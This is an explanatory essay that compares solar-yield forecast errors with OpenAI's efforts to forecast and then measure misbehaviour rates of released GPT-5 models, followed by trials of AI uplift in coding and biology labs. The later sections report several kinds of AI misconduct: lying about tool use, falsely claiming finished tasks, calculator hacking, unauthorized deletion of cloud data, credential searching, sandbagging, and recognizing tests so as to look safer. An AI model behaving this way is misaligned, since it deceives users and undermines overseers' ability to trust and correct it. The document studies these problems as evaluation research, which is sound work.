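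Other haircuts involve no fixed percentage. pv magazine USA's *From development to bankability* (2025) explains that when the developer's estimate differs from the independent engineer's, the bank will probably use the engineer's. This removes some of the developer's optimism, but not any bias that the engineer's model shares.

Caballero argues in *How Solar PV Yield Risk Shapes Project Design, Investment, and Bankability* that taking a fixed percentage off every year's output for 20 or 25 years is too crude and can make a sound project look unaffordable. Lenders usually manage the risk instead through financing terms such as reserve accounts, guarantees and limits on payments to owners.

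Suppose the loan agreement stops payments to the owners whenever coverage drops below 1.15. The 100 GWh plant must then produce about 91.4 GWh for the owners to be paid. If the forecast is right, the plant falls short in about 7% of years, but if the true median is 94 GWh, it falls short in 33%. The limit keeps cash in the project for the lender, so the owners bear the cost of the forecasting error.

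Many tax equity investors invest through a partnership in which their share of the benefits drops once they have earned an agreed return. If output is low, they reach that return later, so the developer waits longer for a larger share. According to Elser, tax equity investors commonly use the ten-year P99 to plan for this delay.

Elser also notes that the parties largely settle the loan-sizing rules and commercial terms before the detailed technical review. An engineer who finds an inflated estimate during that review may therefore upset a deal the parties have already negotiated.

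### The solar revenue put

Matsui and colleagues based the solar revenue put, kWh Analytics' insurance against low output, on contracts that some gas-fired power plants use. A gas plant's operator controls how much the plant produces but not the market price, so the contract guarantees a minimum revenue. The operator of a solar plant with a long-term sales contract knows the price but not how much the plant will produce.

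*Towards predicting site annualized probabilistic performance ratios using the kWh Analytics database*, by Garcia, Barriga and colleagues, describes a policy that covers up to 95% of the forecast P50. If weather, equipment failure or construction flaws cause output to fall below the agreed level, the insurer pays the difference. According to Greentech Media's *Production insurance for your solar project from Swiss Re and kWh Analytics*, the insurer Swiss Re agreed to carry the risk itself.

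With a guarantee of 95 GWh, the 100 GWh plant would receive $360,000 if it produced only 86 GWh in a year. Its yearly revenue could not fall below $3.8m, or $2.8m after running costs and before the insurance premium. A bank might then accept a coverage ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.3, which would raise the yearly loan payment from $2.31m to $2.61m and allow a 13% larger loan.

Owners have used the policy to borrow more. pv magazine USA's *Expanding solar finance and leverage warrants increased solar revenue insurance* (2023) describes a developer who added a 20-year policy to a 70 MW group of projects after the financing closed, so that the lenders would increase the loan. Garcia and colleagues gave a maximum term of ten years, but later policies have longer terms. North American Clean Energy's *kWh Analytics’ Solar Revenue Put Protects Matrix Renewables’ New Solar Projects* reports one that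 covers 143 MW for the full 26-year debt repayment period.

The insurer needs its own estimate of output to set a price. Average payouts under the 95 GWh guarantee would be about $27,000 a year if the P50 of 100 GWh is right, but about $117,000 if the true median is 94 GWh. An insurer that relied on the customer's P50 would lose money on plants with inflated estimates. Garcia and colleagues therefore calculate the likely range of output from the records of similar plants.

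Srinivasan, who headed the insurance products at kWh Analytics, argues that this gives investors useful feedback, because a high price is a sign that the P50 may be too high. The argument is reasonable, but a high price can also reflect the insurer's profit margin or its uncertainty about a new design. Also, only investors who ask for a quote get this feedback.

In 2020 Matsui wrote that the insurers had paid all claims in full within 30 days, and presented the claims as a sign of the wider shortfall. Claims alone are weak evidence of that, because even a plant with an accurate P50 would trigger a claim in about one year in five if the guarantee were set at 95% of P50 and annual output had a standard deviation of 6%.

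### Whether margins encourage higher forecasts

A lender protected by a margin has little reason to find out why a forecast was wrong, as long as the loan payments keep coming. The owners have a stronger reason because they absorb most of the loss, but they have already paid for the plant by the time the loss appears. kWh Analytics estimated that investors in planned projects with P50s 5 to 10% above those from its own model would typically earn returns 30 to 40% lower than they expected.

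A routine haircut could also make forecasts worse. If a bank deducts 5% from every P50, a developer with an honest estimate of 100 GWh gets credit for only 95 GWh, while one who submits 105.3 GWh for the same plant gets credit for 100 GWh. Developers would then have a reason to look for higher estimates, and engineers who had corrected their models would lose work to those who had not. The bank might respond with a larger haircut.

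No published study appears to have measured whether this happens in solar. The motive and the opportunity both seem to exist, because a high estimate can win an engineer business and developers often consult several engineers, as Dumoulin-Smith reports. Since the parties usually agree on the loan-sizing rules early, developers may also know what P50 they need for the loan they want.

But competition could have pushed estimates up even if lenders had not applied haircuts. In Renewable Energy World's *Managing solar P50 estimates*, Anand Narayanan of the solar owner Arevon points to pressure on profit margins and more complex modelling. Brian Grenko of the engineering firm VDE Americas blames many small changes in assumptions and says that P50s now describe output "when everything goes as planned". Neither mentions haircuts as a cause.

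A developer's incentive to inflate a forecast also depends on the type of haircut. If a bank cuts every forecast by a fixed percentage, a developer gains by submitting a higher number. That gain disappears if the bank uses its own engineer's estimate instead, or if an insurer sets its price from plant records. A researcher could test the effect of a haircut by comparing the forecasts a bank received before and after changing its standard one, using the plants' later output to check whether the forecasts had become more inflated.

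## Forecasting how often a released AI model will misbehave, then checking

AI developers can compare their forecasts with outcomes much as solar engineers did, at least for misbehaviour that is common enough to measure. OpenAI did so for its GPT-5 models and published the results in June 2026. Its forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. But on average they were no more accurate than assuming a new model would behave like the previous one, and the largest errors were underestimates of misbehaviour.

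### What makes a forecast checkable

Nobody can check a developer's claim that its new chatbot rarely makes up facts unless the developer defines "rarely" and specifies which conversations the claim covers.

To make the claim checkable, the developer would have to describe the behaviour in enough detail that two people would label most replies the same way. It would also have to name the uses the claim covers, such as all ChatGPT conversations or one company's coding tasks. It would have to choose a fixed grader (the people or program that label the replies), predict a rate with a range, and set dates for measuring the outcome. Before anyone sees the results, it would have to save all this in a record that can't be changed later. For example, it could predict that from day 7 to day 21 after release, its grader will flag between 100 and 250 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies for made-up facts.

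The grader counts misbehavior as a solar plant's meter measures output. If the developer switches to a stricter grader that flags twice as many replies, a forecast that was perfect under the old grader will look 50% too low. Without a range, nobody can tell whether an outcome of 150 confirms or contradicts a forecast of 100.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which Chan wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI in 2024, proposes requiring developers to make predictions about their models and scoring those predictions. In its main example, a regulator is deciding whether to approve a high-risk model. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator writes more tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. The regulator describes the new tests in detail, prevents the developer from running them, and asks the developer to predict whether the model will succeed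 at each task. If only about half of these yes-or-no predictions are right, the developer probably does not understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

Chan raises several doubts about the idea. Running the additional tests may be more useful than predicting their results, and the scores would reveal little if everyone predicts badly. Underestimating a dangerous capability can also do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that penalizes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate.

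In Chan's scheme, a developer predicts the result of another test, so the prediction could be accurate and the developer could still be wrong about how the model behaves in real use. OpenAI's study instead compares predictions with the model's behavior in real use.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

Williams and colleagues divide their method, deployment simulation, into five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
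2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader, with a fixed instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each release after GPT-5 had forecasts for 20 categories, for a total of 60 forecasts. Eleven categories cover content and conduct towards users that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as extremist propaganda or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

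The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, like a solar hindcast. Only those for GPT-5.4 came close to being real predictions. The table compares them with a solar estimate.

| Requirement | Solar yield estimate | GPT-5.4 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Energy delivered | 20 categories of misbehaviour |
| Uses covered | One plant at one site | ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models |
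| Measurement | Electricity meter | GPT-5 Thinking as grader, with fixed instructions |
| Prediction | P50, P90 and P99 | One rate per category, with a margin for sampling error only |
| Dates | Each year of operation | Day 7 to day 21 after release |
| Frozen record | Estimate used in the financing | Public registration on 6 March 2026, revised on 20 April |

The study excluded business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, temporary chats, and software that connects to the model directly. A forecast that was accurate for the remaining conversations could still be wrong for a company using the same model to handle customer complaints.

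On 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers filed revised forecasts based on a more realistic simulation. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit the results.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Fixing each one made the simulation look worse by comparison, and they published the results from before and after the corrections.

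### How often the forecasts got the direction right

Williams and colleagues first compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests that OpenAI uses in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). These tests are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They cover only nine of the 20 categories, so the three releases provide 27 comparisons.

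| Actual change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Older tests right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation correctly predicted error trends in 74% of all 27 comparisons. It was right for 12 of the 13 large changes but did little better than chance for small ones. The Decoder reported that the simulation was right 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the large changes.

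Three of the six large changes that the older tests missed involved extremism. None of the models failed any extremism prompts, so the tests could not distinguish them. In real use, the extremism rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation correctly predicted an increase.

Before a release, a developer does not know which changes will turn out to be large, so it needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. The published rates include 12 predictions of at least a 1.5-fold change. Ten had the right direction, and in seven of those the actual change was also at least 1.5-fold. Both wrong predictions were too optimistic about GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that help with violent crime would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter. It also predicted a 44% fall in graphic violence, but the rate barely changed.

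The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, and the audit of real conversations found none. A kind of misbehaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such kinds, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

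This reasoning assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs ten times, and there is little evidence for that. Williams and colleagues showed that an audit of the GPT-5.1 simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but that was one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

### How close the predicted rates came

The 60 predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 10 cases when there are actually 15, or the reverse.

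The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any method that ranks made-up facts far above extremism will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Correlation also doesn't measure bias, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

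The researchers had planned a stricter test, which compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. For a predicted rate *p* and *K* flagged replies out of *N*, they calculated:

Score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the actual outcome a higher probability. An error on common behaviour tends to change the score more than the same percentage error on rare behaviour.

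The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The results do not support the prediction that the simulation would do better (p = 0.66). A few categories largely determined the average.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
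| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Rates per 100,000 replies.*

The simulation was very useful for forecasting lies about tools, which tripled. It was misleading for calculator hacking, which also tripled although the simulation's forecast implied a steep drop. The overall result is closer to a draw than a defeat for the simulation, because it would have had the better average score if made-up facts were excluded.

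The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many ways, while the simulation has its own errors. The no-change assumption is hard to beat when little changes, but nobody knows beforehand whether little will change.

The forecasts that OpenAI filed before the release beat the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories and the older tests in seven of nine, but neither average difference was statistically significant. After the corrections, the forecasts beat the older tests on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

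### Whether the errors lean low

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high, and 1 matched the outcome. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias.

Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The published tables for the two earlier releases cover only the nine categories shared with the older tests, and they contain another five errors of that size, all of them also too low. The ten errors are not independent, because they come from the same software and some categories appear more than once. Still, random scatter would have produced some large overestimates.

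In some categories, the error was nearly the same for all three releases. The harassment forecasts, for example, were 55%, 52% and 58% of the actual rates. In solar forecasting, a repeated error like this is called a bias, and a forecaster can correct for it.

One way to correct a forecast is to simulate both the old and the new model on the same conversations, then apply the relative change between them to the old model's actual rate. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a drop of 3%. Applying that drop to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4, so the corrected forecast is much closer than the simulated rate of 36.5. Across the nine categories with published figures, however, the correction would have improved four forecasts and made four worse.

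OpenAI's forecasts also have no equivalent of the P90. The researchers published a margin for sampling error, which shows how much a rate might vary between random samples, but not how far off the whole method might be. Judging roughly from the 20 outcomes, OpenAI would have had to multiply each forecast by a little over three to set a level that only 10% of the actual rates exceeded. The harassment forecast of 36.5, for example, would have had an upper level of about 120. In the solar example, the P90 is only 8% below the P50.

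### Where the errors came from

The simulation can go wrong because it does not reproduce the real product or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running the simulation again after release, this time on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two parts:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rerun ÷ actual rate) × (forecast ÷ rerun)

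The first part measures how well the simulation imitates the product, and the second measures the effect of changed use. Suppose the forecast was 20, the rerun gives 25 and the actual rate was 50. The rerun gave half the actual rate (25 ÷ 50) because the simulation missed some misbehaviour, and the forecast was a fifth below the rerun (20 ÷ 25) because use had changed. Together, these errors made the forecast 40% of the actual rate. A forecast can also be right by luck if the two errors cancel, as when the forecast and the actual rate are both 50 but the rerun gives 100.

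The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with the actual factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it.

When a solar plant produces less than forecast, engineers can adjust for the year's sunshine to help find the fault in the rest of the forecasting model. Adjusting an AI forecast for changes in how people use the AI model helps in the same way. But changed use is harder to set aside than the weather, because a more capable AI model leads people to try new tasks, whereas a solar plant doesn't affect the sunshine. Users may also never return to their old habits, so the effect may not average out over the years as differences in sunshine tend to.

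In many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Users were not the only cause, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time. A forecast for the second and third weeks after release could therefore be right for those weeks and wrong two months later. Williams and colleagues think it would have been better to sample only the most recent conversations.

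### Whether models can tell a simulation from real use

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness." Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

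| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-Bench (coding test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

Conventional tests are often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The copy misclassified 5% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

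The close match between real use and simulation is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily tell them apart in ordinary chat. But forecasts from realistic simulations can still be inaccurate. The GPT-5.4 simulation used the same kind of realistic conversation and missed most of the calculator hacking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real tasks was 0.76%, but a mixture of models had carried those out, so part of Astra's higher rate in simulation may reflect its own habits. When OpenAI compared only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check cannot catch a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

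Conventional tests did much worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Simulating agents that use tools

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sometimes deletes things, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the response to each command.

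The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. An AI judge saw the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the model imitating the tools had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

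They had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may overstate how well the method works. The figure was 42.6% in the later Astra simulation, which used a newer model as judge. The simulation may have become less realistic, or the judge may have become better at recognizing a simulation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports one comparison between these simulations and later behaviour. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unauthorized actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the simulated conversations came from staff use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage over one based only on the older model.

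The simulation predicted less serious misbehaviour from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged it in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. Monitoring staff use of Astra could test both predictions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so its researchers tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

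In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling. Both researchers also worked on the main study, so this is not an independent replication.

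Estimates from the public data were much less accurate for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must come from different kinds of average, and a few extreme misses may have produced the 37. WildChat contains little agent-like work, which plausibly explains the larger errors. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

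Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model was unsure of.

They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 that were also ranked using Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, the two rankings closely matched. They had no real conversations from the other companies, so they could not check the ranking against actual use. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, instead of the serious misbehaviour Petri is meant to find.

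### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy without other safeguards. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

The GPT-5.6 card, published two months later, was the natural place to compare those forecasts with real use. OpenAI wrote that it could not do so fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

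OpenAI's new card forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-5.5. But it also predicted that the two models would produce about the same amount of forbidden content, and harassment was not among the categories with a significant change. Most of the drop therefore probably came from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. A reader comparing the two cards would see a large improvement in safety that OpenAI did not claim.

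The GPT-5.6 card reports how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. OpenAI obtained these figures by running GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, so they exclude any error from changes in use and are weak evidence of how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is only weakly reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation had underestimated that behaviour 21-fold.

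OpenAI had good reasons to improve its simulation, but it could have preserved the comparison by running the old grader once more on GPT-5.5's real replies while using the new one for GPT-5.6.

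## Whether capability and misuse evaluations run too low or too high

OpenAI's worst errors in forecasting misbehaviour were all underestimates, and US solar estimates also erred mostly in one direction. Tests of what AI models can do show no such pattern. Experts have underestimated how soon models would score highly on difficult tests, but overestimated how much the models would improve the results of people using them.

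### How the same score can be too low and too high

Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks with well-chosen prompts and tools, but solves only 60% with an evaluator's simple prompts. The 60% result underestimates what the model can do. But it can still greatly overestimate how much the model helps ordinary users. If they ask vaguer questions, get correct answers on 40% of the tasks, and manage to put half of those answers into practice, the model helps them finish only 20% of the tasks.

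The difference between 60% and 80% is an elicitation gap. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, through prompts, tools or training. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who had helped run a laboratory trial of AI wrote that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Outside developers may then spend months building tools that make the model more useful. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an elicitation gap is an optimistic error because it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

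A model can also score below its ability by strategically underperforming on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reports that researchers have observed this in experiments. Sandbagging is harder to account for than weak prompting because extra effort by the evaluator may not uncover it.

The drop from 60% to 20% is the gap between benchmark and practice. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and evaluators often choose tasks that a program can grade. Some benchmarks are also faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline booking set.

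Other faults can make a score too high or too low. Some tests use a second AI model to play the customer. When researchers compared these simulated customers with real people in four countries, agents scored lower with the simulated customers on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones. Using a different model to play the customer changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Caban suggests combining such losses by multiplying the fractions of valid information kept at each stage. If a test keeps 70% in its choice of tasks, 80% in its simulation and 75% in its grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% overall. Caban presents this as a rough bound, not a proven rule. It can help readers judge how little to trust a score, but not whether the score is too high or too low.

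Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's results before release and its results in the real world the "evaluation gap". They apply the term to behaviour as well as ability. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have missed the problem.

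### Software developers with and without AI

METR ran a trial in which the forecast and the outcome measured the same quantity. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The researchers then calculated:

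Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 76 minutes with it if the programmers had been right, but it took 119, which is 57% longer than they expected.

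After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Asking users whether a model helped them is therefore a poor way to check a forecast of its usefulness.

Earlier experiments found that AI reduced the time for coding tasks by 21% and 56%. In the experiment with the larger gain, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. METR's participants worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding human reviewers. This contrast suggests that results from simple tasks with visible tests overstate AI's usefulness, but the participants' experience may also have mattered. Becker and colleagues note that less experienced workers tend to benefit more from AI. They examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. The other ten remain unresolved.

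The slowdown did not last. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
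| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect and a 10% saving. The returning programmers' interval also includes the 24% saving that participants had wrongly predicted for the first trial.

METR thinks the true savings were larger, because programmers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

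A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save substantial time. If programmers mostly withheld such tasks, the average for the remaining tasks understates the speedup. The programmers' choice of tasks probably lowered the measured outcome, whereas solar developers' choice of estimates probably inflated the forecasts.

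METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but calls the trial method unreliable. Many programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is no longer a good measure of their output.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on biology tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge would help beginners do practical work.

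The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

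Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, who predicted the results before they came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
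| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 10 points higher |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 8 points higher |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points higher |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 1.4 points lower |

The forecast for the internet-only group might have been right. If the true success rate was 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for the AI group was almost certainly too high, because a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people only about once in a million trials.

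The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI. A rough 95% range for the difference, from 10 points lower to 7 points higher with AI, excludes the predicted gain of 15 points but not a gain of 5.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although chance could plausibly explain the gap (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

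Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it. On the virology troubleshooting test, people with AI scored 27.7% and people without it scored 5.1%. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so these figures are uncertain. Still, the large gap between the computer and laboratory results fits the view that a test score overstates what a novice can do with a model.

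### Why the novices did not do better

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

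The models also gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND studied participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. The task included a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12/29), compared with 21% (12/56) under the original count.

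If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad advice seems to have prevented a substantial number of successes, so the novices' lack of practical skill does not explain the whole result.

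Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A developer who used the 2025 trial as evidence that today's models cannot help novices could therefore underestimate the risk.

Experienced scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than at a computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but benefiting less from it in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests that benchmarks may miss this partly because many use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory data include failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

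### Ability that a test does not bring out

Hints can reveal knowledge that a model does not use on its own. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics records. The agents received the information the laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not applied.

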